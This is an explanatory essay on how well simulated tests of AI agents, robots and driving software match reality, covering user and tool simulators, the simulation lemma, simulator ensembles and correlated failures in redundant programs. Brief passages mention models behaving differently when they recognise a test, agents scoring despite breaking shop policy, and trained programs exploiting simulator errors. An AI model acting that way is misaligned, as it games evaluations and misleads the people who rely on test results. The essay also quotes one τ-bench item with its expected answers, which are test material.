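# How well simulated tests of AI systems match reality, and whether many imperfect simulators beat one detailed one

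## What a simulated test is and how it can mislead

A simulated test measures how an AI system behaves in artificial conditions that stand in for real use. Developers use simulated tests for driving software, robots, chatbots and AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by operating other software) because real conditions are expensive or dangerous to arrange and rarely repeat exactly.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a customer service test in which a language model plays Mei Davis, a shopper who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to be told both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and very brief. The model gets these details from written instructions that the agent being tested cannot see. The agent has only the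 shop's policy document, software tools for reading and changing orders, and the simulated shopper's messages. The policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so the agent should make only one change to the shop's database, returning the bottle, and should include the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages. A program checks the database and the messages, and the agent scores one if both are correct and zero otherwise.

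The agent here is the *system under test*. The language model playing Mei Davis and the shop's made-up database are both *simulators*, artificial stand-ins for things the agent will meet in use. A real shopper might give the wrong order number, change her mind halfway or leave before the agent has finished. The *fidelity gap* is the difference between what happens with the simulators and what would happen with real customers and a real shop.

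Other parts of the test also add errors. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could make the return without asking for the customer's confirmation, against the shop's policy, and still score one. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) treats task writing, simulation and marking as separate sources of error that multiply. If they preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, at most 42% remains. Caban offers this as a heuristic, not a theorem. But whatever the percentages, careful marking cannot make up for a poor simulator, because even perfect agreement among markers doesn't show that the simulated conversation was realistic.

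### Kinds of simulator

Simulators of very different construction serve this purpose:

- Physics engines calculate how a robot and the objects around it move. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, list what these programs commonly simplify or leave out, including parts that bend, complicated friction, batteries whose voltage drops under load, and wear.
- Rendered roads are virtual streets with traffic and weather. Programs such as CARLA and BeamNG feed artificial sensor readings to the driving software and move the virtual car according to its commands, so that each decision changes what the software receives next.
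- Learned world models predict what an environment will do next from recorded examples instead of hand-written rules. The model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) predicts what a command line or file system would return, and a grader compares the prediction with the real tool's response.
- User simulators, like the one playing Mei Davis, take the part of the human. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, give the usual reasons for them: recruiting real users for every evaluation is costly and makes comparisons hard to repeat.
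- Simulated software tools are language models that write the reply a booking system or database would have given, which spares developers the work of building one.
- Replayed conversations begin with real people. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, cut off past ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and let an unreleased model write the next reply. The user's words are genuine up to that point, but nobody learns how the user would have answered the new reply.

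A difference between simulator and reality matters to a test only if it changes the result. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore keep the *reality gap*, which lies between the two environments, apart from the *performance gap* of a particular control program π:

G(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

J is the average total reward that the program earns in each environment. A robot that copes with many kinds of floor can score similarly in simulation and in reality, even if the simulated floor is wrong. Conversely, a program trained in a simulator can learn to exploit an error in the physics, so that a small error in the simulated environment produces a large error in the score. The broader term "fidelity gap" covers errors in both the environment and the score.

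A simulator's fidelity therefore depends on what it is used to test. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of driving-system testing at several companies, judged fidelity this way, since a simulator good enough for testing how a car plans its route through traffic may be unsuitable for testing what its cameras detect. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between fidelity, which is how accurately a model represents selected properties of the original, and realism, which is a broader resemblance.

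A simulated user may sound like a real person and still approve faulty work. Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced ten kinds of flaw into their simulated users, for instance by telling them to accept faulty results or to favour one agent, and then applied the evaluation methods of four earlier studies. No method detected more than six of the ten.

### The two jobs of a test

Long before language models, software engineers distinguished two purposes of testing. In *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) separate debug testing, which looks for defects so that engineers can remove them, from operational testing, which assesses how reliable the software already is.

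The notation of *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) makes the difference exact. Let x stand for everything the surroundings do during one test, f(x) for the system's resulting behaviour, and ψ for the set of acceptable behaviours. Finding a failure means finding any x at all for which f(x) lies outside ψ. Estimating how often failures occur means calculating

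P_fail = E[ 1{ f(x) ∉ ψ } ]

The term in braces is one for a failure and zero otherwise, and E averages it over situations, weighted by how often they arise. Estimating this average requires the right mixture of cases, whereas the search needs only one bad case. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) call this mixture the operational profile in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*.

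Finding faults can reveal little about how often a system will fail. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each expected to cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could find dozens of these without making users much safer. A team can also test every category of driving scenario on its list and still not know the probability of a crash, because the list does not include how common each category is.

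Williams and colleagues describe the same two goals for language models. Before release, developers want to see how a model responds in extreme situations that will almost never come up, and to learn which kinds of misbehaviour will occur in ordinary use and how often. Replayed conversations are good for estimating rates because they come from ordinary use, but they are poor at finding rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its experiments at about one occurrence in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Hand-written hostile prompts might expose it on the first day, but they wouldn't show how often it occurs, and the model might behave differently because it recognised the prompts as a test (*evaluation awareness*).

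Different mistakes also matter for finding failures and for estimating how often they happen. Suppose that in a thousand runs a simulator misses ten failures that would really happen and shows ten others that would not. Its estimate of the failure rate is exactly right, but engineers who follow up those ten false reports will be looking for faults that don't exist. Each false report takes one check against reality to rule out. If the aim is only to estimate a rate, nobody may ever check the individual reports, and any error they cause stays in the estimate.

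### What a simulator leaves out and what it makes up

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a user simulator can go wrong, both of which apply to other simulators too. A simulator has *low recall* if it fails to produce things that really happen, and *low precision* if it produces things that rarely or never happen. In the paper's tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played people asking for help with code. It seldom reproduced the terse messages and blunt orders of real users, and it added enthusiastic thanks, greetings and farewells that real users mostly leave out.

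To measure both faults, Mehri and colleagues group conversations by similar behaviour. P(c) is the share of real conversations that fall in group c, and Q(c) is the share of simulated ones that do.

- Forward divergence, Σ P(c) log [P(c)/Q(c)], rises when common real behaviours are scarce in the simulator, which is low recall.
- Backward divergence, Σ Q(c) log [Q(c)/P(c)], rises when the simulator often shows behaviours that are scarce in reality, which is low precision.

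If a habit accounts for 10% of real conversations and 1% of simulated ones, it adds 0.10 × ln 10, or about 0.23, to the forward sum and almost nothing to the backward one. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares both P and Q with their average. It responds to both faults and is zero when P and Q are identical.

Low recall limits *coverage*, the share of real situations, or of real failures, that a set of tests reaches. More runs do not help if the simulator cannot produce the situation at all. Low precision can lead to *false alarms*, failures that appear in simulation but would not happen in reality. However, an unrealistic situation that the system handles well only wastes a run, and an ordinary situation can raise a false alarm if the simulated brakes are too weak. For driving tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues call the two dangers false confidence, when the system does better in the simulator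 than it would on the road, and false alarms.

Testers can count both faults in simulated software tools because they can compare the simulated answers with the real tool's. In *SynthTools* (2025), a language model playing the tools responded correctly 94% of the time. Of its mistakes, 58.3% were rejections of valid requests and 10% were acceptances of requests that the tool should have refused. *SynthTools* treats this imbalance as favourable because the program that generates its data tries again after a rejection. In a test, the same imbalance would tend to cause false alarms, because a competent agent would appear to have made a bad request.

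Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, found a fault that is harder to notice. They gave seven leading models the current contents of a simulated system, the code of one tool and a request to that tool, and asked for the tool's reply and the resulting changes to the stored data. When nothing should change, the models got the data right at least 97% of the time. When three to six entries should change, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote exactly the right reply in 76.5% of cases but got the data right in 8.5%. The measure is strict, since one wrong entry makes the whole answer wrong, and some entries may depend on information the model cannot recover, such as clock readings. Even so, an agent in such a test would mostly read normal replies while the stored records were wrong, and a scoring program like the one that checks Mei Davis's order examines those records.

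### One detailed simulator, several rough ones, or real people

A *digital twin* is a detailed simulator built to copy one real system. For *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues built one of a California test track from laser scans and photographs, down to the bumps and cracks in the road, and ran a self-driving car in both. In each test, the car turned right while a pedestrian (a dummy, on the real track) crossed hesitantly. Of the selected tests that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. These figures come from a single scenario and an older car, but they show that results in a simulator can differ from results on the real track even when the simulator copies the track closely.

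Some simulators are meant for trying out a method rather than copying a real system. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, a blog post by the computer scientist Nan Jiang on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), calls these "vibe simulators" and contrasts them with digital twins. Jiang had suggested a simulator for a project on wireless networks, and a collaborator objected that modelling the reflections of radio beams would be a huge research project in itself. Jiang wanted only a crude model for testing the whole procedure, from collecting data to evaluating the result, before anyone ran it on the real network. The control program trained in the crude model would be discarded. Success in such a simulator is weak evidence that a method will work in reality, but a method that cannot work even there is probably not worth trying on the real system.

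A rough simulator can therefore be useful for a limited purpose. Whether several of them can do the work of a detailed one is a harder question, and a developer with a fixed budget has three options to compare:

- one detailed simulator, at best a digital twin;
- an *ensemble* of several rough simulators that differ from one another, with a rule for combining their results;
- groups of real people who differ in ways that matter to the system, such as language, age or experience.

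The rule for combining simulators' results affects both coverage and false alarms. Investigating every failure that any simulator shows increases coverage but includes the false alarms of all of them, while counting only the failures that every simulator shows reduces both. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses this stricter rule with three driving simulators, assuming that a failure in all three indicates a true defect in the driving software. That is reasonable if the simulators err independently, but simulators with a common flaw will agree because of it, which is Caban's objection to agreement among markers. No combining rule can recover a *shared blind spot*, a situation or failure that every simulator in the ensemble misses.

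Tests with real people include human behaviour that nobody had to model. But a volunteer playing Mei Davis doesn't have her debt or her water bottle, so some fidelity gap remains. These tests also can't answer questions about tyres on a wet road.

A fair comparison between one detailed simulator and many rough ones gives both approaches the same budget, including construction, computing and payments to participants. If one run in the detailed simulator takes as long as twenty in a rough one, the rough simulators should get twenty times as many runs, reduced to account for the time testers spend checking their false alarms. The better approach is then the one that finds more distinct real failures or, if the aim is to estimate a rate, comes closer to the true rate.

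*SimFusion* (2026) screens driving tests in a simpler simulator that needs less computing, and skips the detailed simulator for tests that pass. Across three case studies, this found on average 2.1 times as many failures as using the detailed simulator alone. When the researchers ran a sample of the skipped tests in the detailed simulator, 20% failed in a study of emergency braking and 16% in a study of a motion planner called FrenetiX. These percentages show how often the two simulators disagreed on skipped tests, but not how many of the failures would occur on a road.

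## What mathematics says about one accurate simulator and many inaccurate ones

An error in a simulator matters more in a long test than in a short one, because one wrong reply can change everything that follows. The *simulation lemma* quantifies this by limiting the gap between a system's score in a simulator and its score in reality, given how accurate the simulator is at each step. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced the lemma while studying programs that learn by exploring an unfamiliar environment. For several simulators, the useful results come from elementary probability and depend mainly on whether the simulators make the same mistakes.

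### Small errors over many steps

At each step of a test run, the system acts and its surroundings respond. For example, the agent serving Mei Davis sends a message or calls a tool, and the simulated shopper or shop replies. The one-step error, ε, is the distance between the simulator's probabilities for that reply and the real ones. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any event. If a simulated shopper confirms a return 60% of the time, real shoppers confirm it 50% of the time, and their replies are otherwise alike, the error is 0.1.

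Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, restate the lemma for a language model that manages simulated workers. In the notation used earlier for the performance gap, it reads

G(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) | ≤ R_max × Σ E_real[ ε(h, a) ]

Scores range from zero to R_max. The sum runs over the steps of the test, h is everything that has happened up to a given step, and a is what the system does next. E_real averages over what happens when the system runs in reality, so an error counts in proportion to how often the system reaches the situation where the error occurs.

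In the proof, reality and the simulator run side by side from the same starting point. While the two histories are identical, the system has the same information in both and takes the same action. The real and simulated replies can be paired so that they differ with probability exactly ε. The chance that the histories ever differ is then at most the sum of the one-step errors. The two scores are equal if the histories never differ, and otherwise they differ by at most R_max.

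If a simulator has an average error of 0.01 per step on a 50-step test scored from 0 to 1, the bound on the difference between the simulated and real scores is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. A simulated score of 0.8 is then compatible with any real score from 0.3 to 1. At 100 steps the bound is 1, which rules out nothing because two scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than that. To guarantee a score within 0.1 of the real one over 100 steps, the simulator would need an average error of 0.001 per step.

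The lemma is pessimistic partly because it keeps adding errors as if a run that has already gone wrong could go wrong again. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) instead tracks the overlap between the real and simulated probabilities. If the error is at most ε in every situation, at least (1 − ε)^t of the overlap remains after t steps. With an error of 0.01, at least 0.605 remains after 50 steps, so the final scores can differ by at most 0.395. After 100 steps, at least 0.366 remains and the scores can differ by at most 0.634. This limit on the difference approaches 1 as the test gets longer but never reaches it.

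This improvement requires the error to be small in every situation. If 0.01 is only an average, the errors may fall on a different 1% of runs at each step. Every run would then have gone wrong after 100 steps, so the total error would reach the original bound of 1.

Lobel and Parr mainly consider total rewards in which later rewards count for less. Suppose each step gives at most one point and a point counts 1% less with every step of delay, so the highest possible total is 100. For a one-step error of 0.01, the older form of the lemma allows the simulated and real totals to differ by 99 points, and theirs by about 50. They also prove that no smaller bound can hold in general. In their example, the real environment gives one point at every step forever. The simulator does the same, except that at each step it has a small chance of falling into a dead end that gives nothing, so its errors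 all lower the score and are never reversed.

Few simulators are as unlucky as that. A lecture by Jamieson, for a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning, states the lemma as an equation, which shows when errors do less harm:

Q_real − Q_sim = γ (I − γP_sim)⁻¹ (P_real − P_sim) V_real

Q is the expected score from a given situation and action, γ is the discount on later rewards (0.99 in the example above), and P holds the probabilities of what comes next. V_real is the score the system would earn in reality from each situation onward. The inverse matrix gives how often the system will visit each situation in the simulator. The formula multiplies each difference between the real and simulated probabilities by V_real for the situation that comes next, then adds up the results over those visits.

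If the agent succeeds 90% of the time after a shopper confirms a return and 70% of the time otherwise, a simulated shopper who confirms 60% of the time instead of 50% raises the score by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The lemma's bound on this error is 0.1. Another error may lower the score and cancel this one. But the calculation requires V_real, the real scores that the test was supposed to replace, so it is more useful for explaining a gap between simulated and real scores than for predicting one.

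The bound is also hard to apply to conversations. A simulated shopper rarely words a request exactly as a real one would, so an error measured on exact wording is probably close to 1 at the first message. A tester has to group messages that the agent will treat alike and compare how often each group occurs, and the result is only as good as the grouping. Ahmed and Khalil do not estimate their simulator's one-step errors, and they point out that the bound therefore gives no numerical guarantee.

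The bound needs a separate term for errors in scoring the test. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides the gap into four parts: what the agent observes, what its actions do, how the environment changes and what earns a reward. Errors in the first three change the course of a run, and the lemma accounts for them in ε. An error in the fourth can change the score of a run that went exactly as it would have in reality, and the size of that error is added directly to the bound.

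### Accuracy where the tested system goes

Because the lemma weights errors by visits, one simulator can be accurate for one system and inaccurate for another. Suppose a simulated shopper gives an unrealistic reply half the time when someone disputes a charge. For an agent that faces a dispute in one run out of a thousand, this adds 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 to the bound. For an agent whose brusque messages provoke disputes in half its runs, it adds 0.25. If the simulated shoppers give in too easily, the brusque agent may score higher than the other agent in simulation, although it would do worse with real customers.

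The simulated tools that Liu and colleagues tested have a weakness of this kind, since most of their errors occurred when the stored data had to change. These errors would constantly affect an agent that edits several orders at once, but rarely one that mostly looks things up. A developer who has checked a simulator against reality with one agent therefore has to check it again if a new agent behaves differently.

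Training a program inside the simulator makes the problem worse. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) note that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on a single crucial transition, which the program then learns to visit repeatedly. They therefore judge a simulator by its largest performance gap across all the control programs of interest rather than by its average error. In their experiments on control tasks, building simulators this way reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that most affect the score.

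Dann and colleagues also rank four standards that a simulator might meet, from the most demanding to the least:

- Whole runs in the simulator have nearly the same probabilities as whole runs in reality, for every control program. This is the ideal behind a digital twin.
- Single steps have nearly the right probabilities in the situations that the relevant programs visit.
- Every relevant program gets nearly the right score.
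- The best achievable score is nearly right, even if every other score is wrong.

The last standard is too weak for testing, since a simulator could meet it and still produce wrong scores for every system except a perfect one. The first standard can waste effort. Dann and colleagues imagine a room in which a television shows static. A simulator without the static is a poor copy of the room, but it gives every program the right score if the static has no effect on the task. They recommend the second standard, with extra weight on errors that affect the score. A developer who builds a digital twin of a whole test track may thus pay for a lot of detail in places where the car never goes, or where the detail would not change how it behaves.

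A single figure for a simulator's accuracy hides this variation. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) describe the gap as a function of the robot's situation and the command it receives, so that an engineer can plan cautiously where the gap is wide. They also allow for randomness. When they tested a controller designed as if Gazebo, a detailed robot simulator, always responded in the same way, a small simulated wheeled robot collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point. Their function measures the gap between a simple mathematical model and Gazebo, which they assume is close to reality. It does not measure the remaining gap between Gazebo and a real robot.

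### Several simulators looking for failures

Suppose a detailed simulator catches 80% of the failures a system would have in reality, and four rough simulators catch 50% each. A team runs every test in all four rough simulators and investigates if any of them shows a failure (the *any-alarm rule*). If the rough simulators miss failures independently, all four miss a given failure with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Together they catch about 94%, compared with 80% for the detailed simulator.

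Now suppose that 30% of real failures are invisible to all four, perhaps because each of them leaves out wear on the brakes. Each still catches 50% of all failures, so it must catch 50/70, or 71%, of the visible ones. The four together find nearly all the visible failures:

0.70 × (1 − 0.286⁴) ≈ 0.70

The ensemble now catches about 70% of real failures, fewer than the detailed simulator. Adding more simulators with the same blind spot would not help, since even a hundred of them could not exceed 70%. With these figures, the four rough simulators catch fewer failures than the detailed one once their shared blind spot covers more than about 18% of real failures.

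The benefit of adding a simulator depends on how many failures it catches that the others miss. If the detailed simulator catches 80% of failures both inside and outside the blind spot, adding it to the four rough ones raises the share of failures caught from 70% to 94%. A fifth rough simulator of the same kind would add less than one percentage point.

Some theoretical guarantees for sets of simulators assume that one simulator in the set matches reality. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) makes this assumption to keep the problem tractable when it studies programs that train on the whole set without knowing which simulator is the accurate one. The assumption is a strong one for *domain randomization*, in which engineers draw a simulator's uncertain settings, such as friction or weight, at random for each run. Every version comes from the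 same program, and if that program cannot represent a worn brake, no setting will produce one. Domain randomization has nevertheless helped robots cope with reality. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this success, for which there is little theory, with methods of correcting a simulator's bias, which depend on fidelity.

The any-alarm rule also increases false alarms. Suppose that each rough simulator shows a failure in 10% of the tests that the system would really pass, again independently. At least one of the four then raises a false alarm in 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, of those tests. The *unanimity rule*, which counts a failure only if all four simulators show it, reduces false alarms to 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, but catches only 0.5⁴, or 6%, of real failures. Four simulators can therefore catch far more real failures than one, or far fewer, depending on the rule that combines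 their results.

Rules between these extremes require two or three alarms:

| Alarms required | Real failures caught, independent misses | Real failures caught, 30% shared blind spot | False alarms, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (any-alarm) | 94% | 70% | 34% |
| Two | 69% | 65% | 5% |
| Three | 31% | 47% | 0.4% |
| Four (unanimity) | 6% | 18% | 0.01% |

The shared blind spot makes the any-alarm rule miss a quarter of the failures it would otherwise catch, but it affects the two-alarm rule very little. The stricter rules catch more failures with the blind spot than without it, because simulators that miss the same failures also tend to catch the same ones. With the blind spot, requiring two alarms instead of one lowers coverage by five percentage points and removes most of the false alarms.

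False alarms matter more when failures are rare. Suppose a system would fail 20 tests out of 1,000. If the simulators' errors are independent, the any-alarm rule finds about 19 of the failures and adds 337 false alarms, so only about one alarm in nineteen is real. Requiring two alarms finds about 14 failures and adds 51 false alarms. Requiring every simulator to raise an alarm finds about one failure and almost never adds a false alarm. A team that can easily check a suspected failure may prefer the any-alarm rule, but its 356 alarms are probably too many to check if each one takes a day on a test track.

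The team could instead rerun only the flagged tests in the detailed simulator, which would take about 356 detailed runs instead of 1,000. If the detailed simulator's misses are independent of the other simulators' misses, this procedure catches 0.94 × 0.80, or about 75%, of real failures. Running all the tests in the detailed simulator would catch slightly more.

A unanimous result is trustworthy only to the extent that the simulators' errors are independent. Suppose a shared flaw, such as tyres that grip too little, makes all four simulators raise a false alarm together in 5% of the tests that the system would really pass. Each simulator can still have an overall false alarm rate of 10%, but the rate under unanimity is now about 5%, which is 500 times the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent.

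### Several simulators estimating a rate

To estimate how often a system fails, a team would normally average the simulators' results. Let each simulator's estimate differ from the true rate by a *shared bias* b, which is the same for all, plus an error of its own with *variance* v. The *correlation* ρ measures how far these remaining errors move together: it is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The expected squared error of the average of n simulators is

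b² + v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The second term above is the variance of the average error. The variance of the sum of n errors is made up of n variances, each equal to v, and n(n − 1) covariances between different simulators, each equal to ρv. Averaging divides this total by n², which gives v/n + (n − 1)ρv/n.

Only the term with n in the denominator shrinks as the ensemble grows. For ten simulators with a correlation of 0.5, the factor after v is 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55. For independent simulators the factor is 1/n, which equals 0.55 when n is about 1.8, so the ten are equivalent to about 1.8 independent simulators, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to two.

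Averaging does not reduce the bias b, because it is the same in every estimate. Suppose that rough simulators overstate the failure rate by 2 percentage points on average and that their remaining errors have a standard deviation of 4 points, so b² is 4 and v is 16. One simulator then has a typical error of √20, or 4.5 points. Averaging ten with a correlation of 0.5 reduces the error to √12.8, or 3.6 points, and adding more cannot bring it below about 3.5. Averaging ten independent simulators would reduce it to 2.4. A single detailed simulator with a typical error of 3 points is therefore more accurate than the average of any number of these correlated simulators, but less accurate than the average of ten independent ones.

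The spread of the ten estimates does not show this, because it reflects only the errors that the simulators do not share, which have a variance of v(1 − ρ), here 8. Treating the ten as independent would give a standard error of √(8/10), or 0.9 points, a quarter of the real error. The spread does not depend on b, and it cannot separate ρ from v, because uncorrelated errors with a variance of 8 would produce the same spread. Estimating b and ρ therefore requires comparing the simulators with real results or known cases.

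### Blends of simulators

A team can also combine simulators before testing, by drawing one at random for each run. The result is a blend, or *mixture*. If Q₁ to Qₙ are the simulators' probabilities for whatever may happen in a run and w₁ to wₙ are their shares of the runs, the blend is the weighted average of the Qs. For any convex measure of distance D from the real probabilities P,

D(P, Σ wᵢQᵢ) ≤ Σ wᵢ D(P, Qᵢ)

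If a distance measure is convex, a blend of simulators' probabilities is never further from reality than the simulators are on average. Total variation is convex because, in the blend, an excess in one simulator can offset a shortfall in another but can never add to it. Jensen–Shannon divergence and the forward and backward divergences of Mehri and colleagues are also convex.

The blend can still be worse than its best member. Suppose half of real customers give their order number in the first message. If one simulated customer does so 30% of the time and another 70%, each is off by 20 percentage points, but an equal blend is exactly right. If the two do so 50% and 90% of the time, an equal blend does so 70% of the time. It is off by 20 points, the average of their errors of 0 and 40, while the first simulated customer alone would have been exactly right. Blending helps most when the errors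 lie on opposite sides of the truth. If every simulated customer gives the order number too often, any blend of them will too.

A blend of simulators can cover behaviours that one of them leaves out. If real customers sometimes hang up and simulated ones never do, the simulator's forward divergence is infinite. In an equal blend of n simulators, every behaviour of every member appears at least 1/n as often as it does in that member. The blend's forward divergence can therefore exceed that of its best member by at most ln n, which is 1.4 for four simulators. The blend also includes each member's invented behaviours, though less often, so it can gain recall and lose precision, much as the any-alarm rule can.

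A blend is a slow way to find failures. If a failure occurs in 2% of runs in one of four simulators and never in the other three, it occurs in 0.5% of runs in the blend. A tester would need 200 runs of the blend on average to see it, compared with 50 in the simulator where it occurs. When the aim is to estimate a rate, the blend's score is the average of its members' scores, so the formula for averages applies.

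### Errors that real trials can remove

Adding more simulators cannot remove a bias they all share, but real trials sometimes can. *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) extends the simulation lemma by tracing a simulator's errors to their sources. In one example, a health programme decides each week where to send its HIV-testing vans. Its simulator, fitted to two years of clinic records, predicts how many new cases a van would find in each neighbourhood.

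The records reflect what earlier staff knew and did not write down. Suppose that a van in one neighbourhood finds ten new cases in a week when infections are high and two when they are low, and that no record shows which weeks were which. Staff had a good idea, however, and made 80% of their visits in the high weeks. The simulator will predict 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 cases per visit. If infections are now high in only 30% of weeks, a van that goes in any week finds 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. In general, the error is

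Σ r(h) × [ P_past(h | action) − P_now(h) ]

where h is the hidden condition, r(h) is the average result under that condition, and the brackets hold the difference between how often the condition accompanied the action in the records and how often it holds now.

Ten more years of records made in the same way would not change this error of four cases, but a randomized trial would remove it. If the programme picks the weeks at random, its choice does not depend on the level of infection, and the average result of the visits is the figure it needs. Such a trial also corrects for any change since the records were made, which Parikh and colleagues include in the same term.

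Their other main source of error is misspecification, together with the random noise left from fitting the simulator to limited data. A simulator is misspecified if its equations have the wrong form, for example if they assume that two vans find twice as many cases as one when the second finds far fewer than the first. Further trials cannot remove this error, because even the best-fitting straight line cannot match a curve. At each step, the total error is at most the sum of the removable and irremovable parts. Parikh and colleagues set aside a third part, which comes from ignoring how past events bear on hidden conditions, because it fades over time in the systems they consider.

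"Irremovable" applies to a simulator whose equations don't change. A trial with one van in some weeks and two in others would show the misfit, and somebody could then write better equations. That person would have to look for the fault and understand it, because feeding the new results into the old simulator would not be enough.

The same division applies to an ensemble. If four teams fit their simulators to the same clinic records, all four will overestimate the neighbourhood's effect, and their agreement will look like confirmation. This shared error is part of b in the formula for averages, and one modest randomized trial could reduce it more than a dozen additional simulators would. Errors in the form of the equations may differ from team to team, so using a variety of simulators might help with those.

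Ahmed and Khalil study a simulator in which a language model works from a file of recorded facts, and they divide the error differently into three kinds: the model's departures from the file, errors from observing something only a few times, and errors about situations nobody observed. Errors from too few observations shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, so halving them takes four times as many. Repeated observation doesn't reduce the model's departures from the file, which reviewers have to find by checking the simulator's output against it. Reducing errors about unobserved situations requires observing those situations.

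Using a system will not always bring up those situations. The vans go where the simulator predicts many cases, so their results soon correct predictions that are too high. Where a prediction is too low, no van goes and the error is never discovered. Parikh and colleagues prove that the loss from unvisited situations can persist however long a programme runs, unless it sends some vans to places where the simulator predicts few cases. In their simulated HIV campaign, a narrow corridor separated a well-surveyed region from a poorly surveyed one, and only planned exploration reached the second. Both this case study and another on stocking vending machines are simulations, so they illustrate the theorems but don't show how large the effect would be in a real city.

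A revised version of the paper gives a limit that applies to any test for a hidden change. If two worlds differ only in certain situations, a test's records look the same in both until it enters one of those situations, and no analysis can tell the worlds apart before then. The test's chance of detecting the change can therefore exceed its false alarm rate by at most its chance of entering a changed situation. For example, a test with a 3% chance of entering one and a 1% false alarm rate detects the change at most 4% of the time.

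Entering those situations involves a loss, since a van in a quiet neighbourhood finds fewer people than it would elsewhere. If the simulator was right all along, that loss brings no benefit. Parikh and colleagues recommend using the simulator to estimate the loss in advance and to choose which real trials to run.

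## Whether separately built models make separate mistakes

An ensemble's benefit depends on how much its members' errors overlap. Measuring that overlap requires models that different people built for the same job, and a record of where each one went wrong. Software engineers, climate scientists and researchers who compare language models have all measured this and found more overlap than chance would produce.

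### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, they fail together on one input in a million. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence statistically in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

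Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have filtered out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

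The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together. If pᵢ is the failure rate of program i and failures are independent, the probability that two or more programs fail on the same input is

P_more = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ) − Σ pᵢ Π_{j≠i}(1 − pⱼ)

The first product is the chance that no program fails, and the sum is the chance that exactly one does. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, uses these to calculate 127 expected joint failures in a million inputs. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations higher, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

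About half of the 45 faults appeared in two or more versions, and versions from different universities shared faults. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot one of the possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

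### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs written in isolation can fail together. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers in some population whose program would fail on input x. Two programmers picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

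P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average failure rate. Independence would give p² alone, so it holds only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that half of all programmers get the same 1% of inputs wrong and that nobody gets the rest wrong. The average failure rate is 0.5%, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.25%, a hundred times as often, even though the programmers worked separately.

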